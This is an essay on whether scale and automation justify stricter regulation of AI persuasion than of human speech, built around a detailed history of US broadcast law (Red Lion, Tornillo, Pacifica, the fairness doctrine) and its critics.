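# Do Scale and Automation Justify Stricter Oversight of AI Persuasion than of Human Speech?

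## Why was broadcasting once regulated more heavily than print?

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe and do, and lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate them more strictly than people who argue, canvass or advertise. In an experiment launched in August 2025 for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbot conversations changed opinions more than short videos of human advocates did, though a conversation and a video differ in more than who is persuading. The United States faced a similar question about radio and television, which it regulated more heavily than print for most of the twentieth century. Its courts accepted two reasons for this. There were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and broadcasts came into the home uninvited and reached children easily. Either reason might also apply to AI, or automation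 might provide a third.

People who worry about AI persuasion often point to its scale, but "scale" can mean at least three things. Reach is the number of people a persuader can address. Throughput is how much a persuader says, and how fast, within one conversation. Supplier concentration is how many conversations depend on the models of a few companies. Broadcasting had enormous reach and a good deal of supplier concentration, but people on the radio talked no faster than anyone else. For AI, there is direct evidence that throughput matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), written partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and traces the AI's advantage to the speed and quantity of the information it supplied. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message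 length. A rule aimed at throughput would look quite different from one aimed at reach, so it matters which one the argument is about.

### Some terms from free-speech law

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, so sermons, election leaflets and sales pitches all count. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, and people disagree about where it begins. A fundraiser who invents a deadline is manipulating donors. It is harder to classify a fundraiser who tells a true and very sad story about one child because it raises more money than statistics about thousands. Any law against manipulation has to draw a line near such cases, and American judges are wary of letting officials draw it, since officials may end up restricting arguments they dislike and allowing those they like.

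The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". It binds state and federal governments, not private companies. Judges have always read it as allowing some rules that affect speech, depending on the kind of rule and the strength of the government's reason. The hardest test is strict scrutiny, under which the rule must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Courts usually apply this test to laws that single out speech for its content, and usually strike them down. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is milder, the interest need only be important, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary.

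Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which limit when, where or how people speak regardless of what they say. The standard example is a limit on sound trucks, the vans with loudspeakers that once toured American towns. Justice Byron White used it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the central case on what broadcasters owe the public. A town may limit how loud the trucks are and where and when they run, so long as the limits are reasonable and apply to everyone. A rule that silenced only the opposition's trucks would not be content-neutral, so it would not qualify for intermediate scrutiny.

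### From interference to licenses to duties

The argument for regulating radio more heavily than print began with a shortage of frequencies. The Radio Act of 1912 required anyone who operated a transmitter to get a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, and at first there were more frequencies than stations. Regular broadcast stations arrived in 1921. By 1923 there were several hundred, and the Secretary had put all of them on two frequencies. He then opened a band of 96 channels. By November 1925 there were almost 600 stations, and 175 more applicants were waiting. Every channel had at least one station, and many had several.

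Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover tried to make room for all the stations by limiting their power and hours. But one court held that he could not refuse a license on the ground that the new station would interfere with existing ones, and in April 1926 another held that he could not restrict frequency, power or hours. In July 1926 he gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Over the next seven months almost 200 new stations went on the air, using whatever frequencies they liked, while older stations switched channels and raised their power at will. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," wrote Justice Felix Frankfurter in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), which recounts this history. In February 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations. In 1934 it replaced the commission with the Federal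 Communications Commission (FCC), which still licenses US broadcasters.

The scarcity rationale holds that government may regulate broadcasters' speech because there are too few frequencies for all who want one. It comes from Frankfurter's opinion in a case brought by the big networks. He reasoned that licensing is unavoidable because the spectrum cannot hold everyone without interference, and that licensing requires choosing among applicants. The networks wanted the FCC to act only as a traffic officer, keeping stations from colliding. Frankfurter replied that Congress had also given it the job of "determining the composition of that traffic". Two applicants for one frequency may both have the money and the technical skill, so the FCC needs another basis for choosing between them. Congress had told it to decide by the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which he took to mean the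 interest of listeners.

If the government gives a license to whoever will serve listeners best, the holder owes listeners that service and can lose the license for failing to provide it. Frankfurter imagined a town with room for only two stations, where one man obtains both licenses and broadcasts the same service on each. The stations' signals don't interfere with each other, but the town gets one service when it could have had two.

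The duties in the NBC case concerned business contracts rather than opinions. After an investigation that began in 1938 and included 73 days of hearings, the FCC found that 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with national networks. Those stations used more than 97% of all night-time broadcasting power, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85%. Network contracts typically barred affiliates from carrying any other network's programs. In the fall of 1939, Mutual, a smaller network with exclusive rights to the World Series, offered the games to stations across the country. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts to keep affiliates from carrying them, including in towns that had no other station, and thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC announced that it would refuse a license to any station bound by such a contract.

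The networks argued that this abridged their freedom of speech. Frankfurter replied that if they were right, every applicant denied a license would have a constitutional complaint. Radio, unlike other modes of expression, "inherently is not available to all", he wrote, and denying a license on a valid public-interest ground does not deny free speech. But the issue would have been "wholly different" if the FCC had chosen among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

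The vote was 5 to 2. The industry complained in the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB 1943 Special Legislative Bulletins* (1943) that the Court had given a government agency "complete control" of American radio, an understandable exaggeration. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, accepted that government had to ration the airwaves. But because radio had become a weapon of authority in Europe, he refused to read into the statute a power over network contracts that Congress had not clearly granted.

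The last step in Frankfurter's argument looks weakest. Interference means that someone must allocate the channels, but not that whoever does so should look at the programs. A lottery or an auction would also have kept stations off one another's frequencies, but Frankfurter discussed neither. He assumed that a commission would have to compare the programs applicants proposed.

### How the fairness doctrine worked

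The fairness doctrine, the most famous of these duties, grew out of the same public-interest standard. In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission declared that the public interest called for "ample play for the free and fair competition of opposing views", and over the next decade it and its successor, the FCC, enforced the idea by refusing licenses and renewals. For most of the 1940s the FCC went further and barred station owners from airing their own opinions. In 1949 it lifted that ban and adopted the fairness doctrine, which it abolished in 1987.

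The fairness doctrine required a station to give adequate time to controversial public issues and to reflect the opposing views fairly. The station did not have to give each side equal minutes, and it could choose the format, whether a news segment, a public-affairs show or an editorial. If no sponsor would pay for the other side, the station had to carry it at its own expense, and if nobody offered a suitable program, the station had to find one. The FCC enforced the doctrine case by case, usually after somebody complained. People often confuse the doctrine with section 315 of the Communications Act, a separate statute that gave candidates for office a right to equal time.

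In 1967 the FCC codified a stricter rule for personal attacks. When a station aired an attack on the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group, during discussion of a controversial public issue, it had a week to notify the target, send a script, tape or summary, and offer a reasonable chance to respond on the air. A station that endorsed a candidate in an editorial had 24 hours to make a similar offer to the rivals. The FCC exempted newscasts, news interviews, attacks on foreign public figures, and attacks that candidates made on each other. Under the general doctrine, a station could ordinarily present the other side itself or pick a spokesman, but after a personal attack it had to offer the airtime to the target.

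### Fred Cook's fifteen minutes

On November 27, 1964, WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station, carried a 15-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis in a series called "Christian Crusade". Hargis discussed Fred J. Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Hargis said Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges against a city official, then worked for a publication sympathetic to communism, defended the accused spy Alger Hiss, and attacked the CIA and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover. He said Cook had now written a book "to smear and destroy Barry Goldwater".

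Cook, who had help from the Democratic National Committee in a wider campaign against conservative radio, demanded free time to reply. The station refused. The FCC ruled that the broadcast was a personal attack and that the station should have sent Cook a tape, transcript or summary and offered him time. It also ruled that the station had to give him the time whether or not he would pay. The station's owner, the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, went to court and lost. A broadcasters' group, the Radio Television News Directors Association, challenged the written rules of 1967 in a different court and won. The Supreme Court took the two cases together and on June 9, 1969 ruled for the FCC in both. No justice dissented, and William O. Douglas, who had missed the argument, took no part.

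In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the broadcasters argued that because nobody can make a citizen or a publisher give equal weight to an opponent's views, nobody can make a broadcaster do it. Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that media differ and that the law may treat them differently. He wrote that people could still communicate if half the country talked while the other half listened, or if half published while the other half read. Radio is different because signals interfere with one another. If 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, all 100 may have the same "right" to one, but 90 must stay off the air or nobody will hear anything.

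On this argument, the ten who get licenses have no better constitutional claim than the ninety who don't. They hold the frequency as "a proxy or fiduciary", managing it on behalf of others, and the government may require them to carry voices from the community that would otherwise have no outlet. White observed that Congress could have gone much further and divided each frequency among several users, each with part of the day or week. Requiring a station to give a few minutes of airtime to the target of a personal attack was a mild form of this sharing.

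In the most quoted part of the opinion, White wrote that "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters" was paramount. He said listeners had a right to receive a suitable range of social, political, moral and other ideas. Neither Congress nor the FCC could take that right away, and a station owner could not do so by airing only people who agreed with him. Free speech is usually understood as a right that the speaker holds and the audience benefits from. On White's view, a rule that limits the speaker can serve the First Amendment.

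One of the two serious objections White had to answer was that stations would avoid controversy altogether, because each controversial program might require them to give an opponent free airtime. White agreed that this would be "a serious matter" but thought it speculative. The networks had covered controversy so far and were not threatening to stop, and if the rules did reduce the amount and quality of coverage, the Court could reconsider the constitutional question.

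The other objection was that scarcity had ended. White cited the FCC's own figures for the hundred largest television markets. Stations or applicants had taken all 264 commercial channels in the established VHF band, but 84 of 297 were still free in the newer UHF band. These figures don't clearly show that the medium was full, and White seems to have known it, because he added an argument that doesn't need full channels. Existing stations, he wrote, had audiences, experience and network ties that a newcomer would struggle to match, and they had these things because the government had picked them early. This argument relies on the government's head start rather than a lack of space. It may be sounder, but it would justify less and less regulation as time went on and owners could point to their own work. White also did not decide whether broadcasting might suffer from economic scarcity even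 after the technical scarcity had gone.

White noted that the FCC had not stopped a station from carrying a program or stating its own views, and had not censored anything or imposed an official view. He wrote that such actions would raise more serious questions, which he did not decide.

### A newspaper wins the same argument

Five years later the Court struck down almost the same rule for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' organization in Dade County, Florida, ran for the state legislature in 1972. The *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him, one of which called him "Czar Tornillo" and said he had led an illegal teachers' strike in 1968. When the *Herald* declined to print his replies, he sued under a 1913 Florida statute. It required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply free, as conspicuously as the original,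 in the same type and up to the same length. Refusal was a crime, though only one other recorded case had come up under the statute in sixty years.

Tornillo's side based its case on a fairly extreme concentration among newspaper publishers. When the First Amendment was ratified in 1791, anyone with a modest sum could start a paper or print a pamphlet. By the 1970s, groups and chains owned nearly half of US dailies, accounting for about three-fifths of circulation, and only 4 percent of large cities had effective newspaper competition. Tornillo's side argued that a few owners held the power to shape opinion, and that government had to step in so the public could hear anyone else.

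In the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger spent several pages laying out this argument and never said it was factually wrong. However valid it might be, he wrote, the remedy required the government to make an editor print something, which was as much a command as an order not to print. Complying would also take typesetting, paper, and space that the newspaper would have used for something else. He thought editors might well decide that the safe course was to avoid controversy, which would reduce election coverage. He held that the law would fail even if compliance cost nothing, because choosing what goes into a newspaper, "whether fair or unfair", is the editor's job.

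The two rulings are hard to reconcile. In 1969 the Court called it speculative that a right of reply would make broadcasters avoid controversy, but in 1974 it gave the same worry about newspapers as a reason to strike down the law. Burger never cited *Red Lion*, and came closest when he remarked that newspapers do not face the "finite technological limitations of time" that broadcasters do. White, who had written *Red Lion*, joined the judgment and wrote separately that the First Amendment puts up a "virtually insurmountable barrier" between government and the content of print. If both cases are right, the difference must be that broadcasters use licensed frequencies, since market power alone, even in a one-newspaper town, was not enough to justify a right of reply.

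### The pig in the parlor

The pervasiveness rationale is the argument that government may regulate broadcast content because it enters the home uninvited and reaches children easily. It comes from a case about swearing on the radio. On the afternoon of October 30, 1973, a New York station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin listed the words nobody could say on the air and repeated them in many combinations. The station had warned listeners beforehand. A few weeks later, a man who had heard the monologue in the car with his young son complained to the FCC.

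The FCC held that the broadcast was indecent under a federal statute but imposed no formal penalty. It put its order in the station's license file, to consider if more complaints came in. It said it wanted to move such language to hours when children were unlikely to be listening, on the model of nuisance law, which mostly restricts where and when people may do something and seldom forbids it outright.

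In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by 5 votes to 4, according to Teaching American History's *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation*. Justice John Paul Stevens contrasted *Red Lion* with *Tornillo* and took it as settled that broadcasting had the most limited First Amendment protection of any medium. He gave two reasons relevant to the case. First, broadcasting had a "uniquely pervasive presence" in American life. It reached people at home, where the right to be left alone is strongest, and because listeners tune in and out all the time, a warning at the start can't fully protect them. Telling an offended listener to switch off, he wrote, is like telling the victim of an assault to run away after the first blow. Second, broadcasts reach children, even those too young to read, while bookshops and cinemas can turn children away.

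Neither reason in *Pacifica* depends on scarcity, so both would apply even if there were a thousand empty channels. *Red Lion* protected people who could not get on the air and the listeners who therefore missed them, while *Pacifica* protected people who heard something they had not asked for.

The ruling is also narrower than its language suggests. Stevens stressed the time of day, and said the Court had not decided whether the FCC could punish a stray expletive in a cab driver's two-way radio conversation or in an Elizabethan comedy. He treated the broadcast as a nuisance, which the FCC could regulate without proving it obscene. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he wrote that if a speaker's opinion is what gives offense, that is a reason to protect it. *Pacifica* therefore does not support a rule against uninvited argument as such. According to EBSCO's summary,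 Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that neither the intrusion into the home nor the children in the audience was enough to justify restricting even swearing.

### A test for special rules

The judges in these cases argued from different features of different media, and it helps to put the same questions to each of them. The four-part test below is a tool for that and has no legal standing; no court applies it. A reason for placing special rules on a medium is a good one if it meets all four conditions:

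1. The feature is real. The medium actually has it at the time of the rule.
2. The feature is distinctive. Media under lighter rules do not have it, or have much less of it.
3. The feature is linked to harm. There is evidence, or at least a good argument, that this feature causes the harm.
4. The rule matches. It reduces that harm and does not do much else.

A rule needs a good reason behind it, but having one does not guarantee that the rule is constitutional. Florida's newspaper law lacked a reason specific to newspapers. Concentration in the industry was real and arguably harmful, but broadcasting was concentrated too. Broadcasting differed from print in its shortage of frequencies.

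The reasoning in *Red Lion* holds up fairly well. Interference was plainly real in 1926, and in 1969 it was still real for the channels people most wanted, though the empty UHF channels show it was becoming a matter of degree. It was also distinctive to broadcasting, since newspapers do not make each other illegible. The answer would be less clear if White had relied instead on the advantages of established owners, because a newspaper with a local monopoly has most of the same advantages, even though it didn't get them from the government.

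White gave little evidence that unregulated broadcasting would cause harm. He reasoned that without the rules, station owners would sell time to the highest bidder and air only people they agreed with. That is plausible, and the attack in Hargis's broadcast did go unanswered. But White did not cite any figures on how often this happened. He also did not consider what else people around Red Lion could hear on their radios, or whether Cook, a working journalist with a book in print, had other ways to answer.

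A right of reply fits the harm closely because it applies only after an attack, goes to the person attacked, and adds speech without removing any. The general duty to be fair fits less closely, because an official has to judge whether a station's whole coverage of an issue was balanced. Both depend on a prediction about how stations will behave. If a station drops controversial programs to avoid giving away airtime, its listeners hear less argument, and the rule has made the harm worse. White's evidence against that possibility was the industry's record so far and a recent speech in which the president of CBS promised that the network would keep covering controversial issues.

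## Why did the scarcity and pervasiveness arguments lose force?

Ten years before *Red Lion*, the economist Ronald Coase attacked the idea that a shortage of frequencies calls for a commission to allocate them. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), he began with what he called a commonplace of economics, that almost every resource is scarce because people would like to use more of it than exists. Land, labor and capital are all scarce, and the American economy usually allocates them by price. A developer can outbid a church for a lot without having to show that he will serve the public better.

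Coase thought that prices would be especially good at allocating radio frequencies because so many different kinds of users wanted them. Besides broadcasters, he listed the police, taxi companies, oil prospectors, and film studios that wished to keep in touch with their stars. His list appears in the passage that opens *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), a chapter on spectrum in the Fraser Institute's book *The Essential Ronald Coase*.

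Justice Frankfurter had treated the chaos of 1926 as a sign that there were too few frequencies. But stations can interfere with each other even when other frequencies are unused. In *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector*, the legal scholar Pauline Trouillard (2024) compares interference to two people trying to sit on the same bench, which can happen in a park full of empty ones. The remedy is a rule about who may use which frequency, and property rights would provide one. Courts could have protected a station's frequency much as they protect a farmer's field, and in 1926 one court was already hearing such a complaint from the Tribune Company.

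Congress eventually adopted prices when it gave the FCC the power to auction licenses in 1993, and the FCC began the next year, according to *The Overly Active Corpse of Red Lion* (Hazlett, Oh and Clark, 2010). Coase's argument refutes the weakest step in Frankfurter's, the inference that because channels must be allocated, programs must be compared. It doesn't solve every problem Frankfurter raised, since one rich man could buy both stations in Frankfurter's imaginary town at auction. A limit on how many stations a person may own would prevent that without requiring anyone to judge his programs.

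### More stations than newspapers

Other critics accepted that scarcity had once justified regulating broadcasters but said it no longer did. The FCC made this case in a 1985 report on the fairness doctrine, which *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), a decision of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, summarizes. By 1984, 96 percent of households with a television received at least five broadcast signals, up from 83 percent in 1972, and the share receiving nine or more rose from 21 to 64 percent over the same period. The number of radio stations had grown by 30 percent since 1974. The total number of broadcast stations rose from 7,411 in 1969 to 15,273 by the end of 2004, while daily newspapers declined.

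These figures weaken the scarcity rationale less than they seem to, because Justice White had measured scarcity by comparing the number of people who wanted licenses with the number available. More stations do not close that gap if more people want to broadcast, and in 1969 the Supreme Court observed that new uses for the spectrum had kept pace with better technology. The government was also giving away licenses that could be worth a great deal of money, so applicants were bound to outnumber licenses. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in 1983 that free licensing was "the cause not the consequence of scarcity" (quoted in Adam Thierer, *FCC v. Fox and the Future of the First Amendment*, 2009).

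The growth in outlets gave listeners more choice, and White had said that listeners' rights came first. But the television networks still had 76 percent of the audience in 1984, down from 90 percent two years earlier.

### A newspaper on a television screen

The most damaging objection came up in *Telecommunications v. Federal Communications* (1986), a D.C. Circuit case about teletext that is usually called *TRAC v. FCC*. Teletext sent pages of news, sports and weather in the brief gaps between television pictures, and viewers with a decoder could read the pages on their screens. In 1983 the FCC had decided that the fairness doctrine and two rules on airtime for political candidates did not apply to teletext, largely because reading it was more like reading a newspaper than watching television. Two advocacy groups sued.

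Judge Robert Bork agreed that broadcast frequencies were scarce but did not see why this justified controlling what broadcasters said. Newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are scarce too, and not everyone who wants to publish a newspaper can. Citing Coase, he wrote that scarcity is "a universal fact", so it cannot explain why the law regulates one medium and not another. He also rejected the argument that the government may control content because it has to prevent interference between broadcasters. Publishers can deliver newspapers only because the government provides streets and directs traffic, and nobody thinks it may therefore supervise the articles.

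Coase had asked whether officials need to allocate frequencies at all. Bork's objection holds even if they do, because they could allocate frequencies without regulating programs. His comparison with streets is weaker, because a broadcast license gives one station exclusive use of a frequency, while rival newspapers can use the same street.

The FCC had also suggested replacing the scarcity argument with the claim that broadcasting has a special power because sound and pictures are so immediate. Bork replied that the court was "unwilling to endorse an argument that makes the very effectiveness of speech" a reason to protect it less. His reply matters for AI because the strongest experimental finding about chatbots is that they persuade effectively. Bork was an appeals judge, and he also rejected the FCC's suggestion because *Red Lion* did not mention immediacy. But his point about effectiveness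 is hard to get around, since nobody thinks a gifted preacher should have fewer rights than a dull one.

Bork called the line between print and broadcasting "a distinction without a difference", but he applied it because the Supreme Court had ruled that broadcast frequencies were scarce, and only the Supreme Court could overturn that ruling. Teletext used those frequencies, so the FCC could not exempt it from the fairness doctrine on constitutional grounds, though it could do so on policy grounds. Bork read a 1959 amendment to the Communications Act as permitting the doctrine without requiring it, which meant that the doctrine was the FCC's own rule and the FCC could repeal it.

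### How the FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine

In the summer of 1982, WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that viewers had not heard the other side. In 1984 the FCC agreed and gave the station 20 days to say how it would correct this. The station's owner, Meredith Corporation, replied that the fairness doctrine was unconstitutional.

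In 1984, the Supreme Court hinted that it might reconsider the scarcity rationale. In *Federal Communications Commission v. League of Women Voters of California*, it struck down a law that barred noncommercial stations with federal grants from broadcasting editorials. The Pacifica Foundation, whose New York station had played the Carlin monologue, was one of the challengers. In footnote 11, Justice Brennan acknowledged the growing criticism of the scarcity rationale but wrote that the Court would not reconsider it without "some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had advanced so far that broadcast regulation might need revision.

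The FCC was eager to send one under its chairman, Mark Fowler, a Reagan appointee and committed deregulator. In its 1985 report, the FCC said that the fairness doctrine worked against the public interest, because listeners had more outlets and because the doctrine made stations avoid controversy. But it kept the doctrine, partly because it thought Congress might have written it into law. *TRAC* removed that worry in 1986. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine mandatory, but President Reagan vetoed it. In August 1987 the FCC ruled 4–0 for Meredith and stopped enforcing the doctrine.

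White had said in 1969 that the Court could reconsider if the rules turned out to reduce coverage of controversial issues, and the FCC now claimed to have evidence that they did. It cited more than 60 reports of stations holding back, most of them from the National Association of Broadcasters, which wanted the doctrine abolished. Some described no particular incident. The manager of two stations in Durango, Colorado, said only that the doctrine made them "think twice". Better evidence came from the Public Media Center, which supported the doctrine. It had warned stations that it would demand free time to reply if they sold advertising on a certain controversy, and more than two-thirds of them refused to sell any. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the Center had itself suggested that stations could avoid the demand by refusing the ads.

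The FCC found another problem that White had not considered. Stations had to air opposing views only if they were "major" or "significant," so an official reviewing a complaint had to decide which views qualified. The FCC feared that this could lead the government to favor some opinions over others, with unorthodox ones suffering most.

When the D.C. Circuit reviewed the decision in 1989, it agreed that the evidence was anecdotal but pointed out that nobody had proposed a better way of collecting it. The doctrine had applied to every station since 1949, so there was no unregulated group for comparison. The judges were "frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way" about whether the doctrine had reduced the overall volume and quality of coverage. They upheld the FCC because courts defer to an agency's judgment of the public interest, and they declined to say whether the doctrine was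 constitutional. Hazlett and colleagues cite a later study of radio after 1987 as statistical evidence that the doctrine had probably discouraged speech. That is better than anecdotes, but it is difficult to separate the effect of ending the doctrine from the effects of other changes in radio.

The FCC had therefore abandoned the rule without showing that frequencies were no longer scarce in White's sense. Under the four-part test, the FCC's strongest objection was that the rule did not match the harm, and that objection would have been just as serious in 1969.

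### People who ask for it

The Supreme Court kept the pervasiveness rationale for broadcasting but repeatedly found that it did not fit other media.

The first of these cases, *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), involved recorded sex messages that people paid to hear by telephone. Congress had banned indecent ones outright, and the government cited *Pacifica* to defend the ban. Justice White, who had also written *Red Lion*, wrote the opinion rejecting this defense. Someone who dials a number to hear a message is not taken by surprise, as a radio listener can be. The FCC had also worked out ways to keep children off the lines, including access codes and payment by credit card. A total ban kept the messages from adults as well.

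*Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) struck down most of a 1996 law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material online where minors could see it. Justice Stevens, who had also written *Pacifica*, found that neither reason for treating broadcasting differently applied to the internet. It could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity", and its contents did not appear on people's screens unless they went looking for them. Parents could also install filtering software. This was a fair description of the early web, but it fits an app that plays the next video automatically less clearly, so the pervasiveness part of *Reno* depends on facts that can change, just as *Red Lion* did.

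*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) was a harder case for the broadcasters' side, because the material did reach homes uninvited. Cable companies scrambled their sex channels for households that had not paid for them, but sounds or pictures sometimes came through. A 1996 law required the companies to scramble the channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most limited the hours, so even paying customers could not watch the channels for two-thirds of the day.

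In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on sexually explicit cable channels by 5 votes to 4. Applying strict scrutiny, Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that a cable company, unlike a broadcaster, could block a channel for one household and leave it on for the next. Another part of the same law already entitled any customer to have a channel blocked on request, but fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked. The government argued that this showed the remedy did not work. Kennedy answered that it might equally show that few parents were worried, and that the government had to prove otherwise. After *Playboy*, a tool that lets individuals block content can defeat a general restriction even if almost nobody uses it.

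Thierer goes further than the Court and argues that broadcasting was never an intruder, because people buy radios and televisions and bring them home, while a free weekly newspaper may arrive on the doorstep unrequested. The newspaper is a good example, but I would not rely much on the point about radios.

Someone who buys a radio agrees to hear voices, but not to hear any particular monologue at two in the afternoon. Thierer concedes that over-the-air radio is still hard for parents to filter. Television sets have had a chip that blocks programs by rating, but *Pacifica* concerned radio, so the ruling has held up best for the kind of broadcast it addressed.

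He also objects that the pervasiveness argument has no natural limit. If a medium loses protection once most households have it, cable and the internet would have lost theirs long ago, and a medium's popularity would become a reason to regulate it.

### Both cases are still law

The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider both precedents in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which arose after the FCC began treating even a single expletive as indecent. The Department of Justice's reply brief still relied on *Pacifica*, describing indecent broadcasts as coming "directly into the home". The Court upheld the new policy on administrative law grounds and left the First Amendment question open.

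Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately that *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* "were unconvincing when they were issued". He objected that they made a constitutional right depend on "transitory facts", and argued that those facts had changed anyway. The number of broadcast stations had doubled, most viewers received them bundled with cable or satellite channels, and the Court had refused to extend the weaker protection to telephone services, cable (in *Turner*, 1994) or the internet. He was open to reconsidering both precedents "in the proper case". Stevens, dissenting, still defended *Pacifica* but agreed that the changes Thomas described called for restraint.

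Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, drew the opposite lesson from the spread of other media. He reasoned that if coarse language was everywhere else, the FCC could reasonably want broadcasting to be "a relatively safe haven" for children. This argument no longer depends on anything special about broadcasting, because any medium could be the haven.

When the *Fox* dispute returned in 2012, the Court ruled for the broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice, and it again avoided the larger question. It has overruled neither *Red Lion* nor *Pacifica*. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in October 2026, Lisa Zycherman notes in *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action* that the FCC restated the scarcity rationale in a notice to broadcasters that May. Both rulings still bind lower courts in broadcasting cases, but they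 are poor precedents for regulating a new medium.

### Regulating half the press

Lee Bollinger, a law professor, defended the double standard without relying on scarcity. In *Freedom of the Press and Public Access* (1976), he accepted that print and broadcasting were not different enough to explain why the law treated them so differently, but he thought the difference in treatment was valuable in itself. A right of access can bring in voices that owners would shut out, but it can also make editors timid and give officials a way to punish critics. Regulating only one part of the press gives the public some of the benefit of access and limits the danger. Newspapers can run the stories that cautious stations drop and report on officials who abuse their power over the stations.

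This is a serious challenge to the second condition of the four-part test, which assumes that a special rule needs a distinctive feature to justify it. Bollinger answers that a rule can be limited to one medium because there is value in leaving another unregulated.

Bollinger's theory explains why lawmakers should not regulate all media, but it gives much less guidance on which half to regulate. He justified choosing broadcasting mainly by history, since it was newer and Americans were used to regulating it. A broadcaster could fairly ask why an accident of timing should deprive it of rights that a newspaper keeps. The theory also works only if the two halves reach roughly the same public, because a newspaper cannot make up for what a station leaves out if the station's listeners never see the newspaper. Each medium added to the regulated half also leaves fewer unregulated media to act as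 a check, so a lawmaker who applied Bollinger's argument to AI would have to explain why AI should join broadcasting in the regulated half.

Benjamin (2002), a law professor who studied unused spectrum, concluded that no other difference between spectrum and print would justify constraining only one of them. Bollinger might have agreed, since he was not looking for a difference between them.

### Was scarcity ever the real reason?

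Trouillard defends the old rulings without relying on scarcity, which she considers a poor explanation that later readers took too literally. She argues that the Court allowed duties on broadcasters because the government had created the market and given a few companies valuable legal privileges within it. A license keeps everyone else off a frequency, so the government could require the license holder to use that advantage for the public's benefit, much as a trustee must manage property for someone else. She adds that the fairness doctrine ended because the FCC changed its policy, not because a court found that scarcity was over.

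The opinions give her some support. White called licensees fiduciaries, and his summary of the ruling cited the government's role in allocating frequencies as well as their scarcity. Her reading also answers Bork's comparison with streets, because an exclusive license is a much bigger favor than the use of a public road.

Trouillard overstates her case in two places, though. Frankfurter gave the limited room on the radio spectrum as his reason for allowing regulation, so scarcity was at least part of the explanation. She is right that ending the doctrine was a policy choice, but the FCC gave the easing of scarcity as one reason for it, and the D.C. Circuit described the growth in outlets as one of two core findings behind the 1987 decision.

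The larger difficulty with Trouillard's argument is that governments grant privileges to nearly everyone. Thierer quotes Bruce Fein, a former FCC lawyer, as observing that lawyers need licenses too, and nobody makes them spend equal time defending clients with opposite views. Newspapers benefit from copyright, so if any legal advantage justified duties about content, *Tornillo* would have come out the other way. Trouillard's argument must therefore depend on how exclusive the privilege is. The most exclusive thing about a broadcast license is that other people want the same frequency and cannot have it, which is close to what White meant by scarcity.

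In *Red Lion*, the government had made a station give time to someone else, and White left open whether it could stop a station from speaking. The stations in *League of Women Voters* held government licenses and also took government money, but the Court still would not let Congress forbid them to give their opinions. Under these two rulings, a license may support a duty to give others airtime, but it does not give the government a general power to silence the station.

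## How did governments use their power over broadcasters?

Lisa Zycherman, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes an account in which the White House and the Democratic National Committee used the fairness doctrine "to harass stations airing right-wing commentary", in a campaign funded largely by political contributions. Fred Cook's complaint came out of that campaign, but Justice White did not know this when he called it speculative that the doctrine would scare stations away from controversy.

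It suited them because complaining cost less than responding. A complainant needed a stamp and the name of a program. The station then had to consult a lawyer, and might also have to answer questions from the FCC and give away airtime it could have sold. A small station could avoid this by dropping the program, so the campaign could succeed without winning a ruling.

Cook had a grievance because Hargis had attacked him by name, and a political party's encouragement did not make his complaint less valid. But the campaign weakens White's evidence that stations would keep covering controversy. It targeted stations like WGCB that carried commentators such as Hargis, and a promise by the president of CBS was weak evidence of how those stations would behave.

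Zycherman reports that the Nixon administration and its allies later used the same method against broadcasters they thought unfavorable to the president. This required no change to the doctrine, which had always applied to whichever stations people chose to complain about.

### Did the doctrine reduce political talk?

It is hard to say how much speech the complaints suppressed. The Public Media Center's warning letters suggest that a threat alone could work. The main statistical evidence is a 1997 study by Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa, who compared radio formats before and after the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987. They found that news and talk grew afterward, and took this as a sign that the doctrine had held such programming back.

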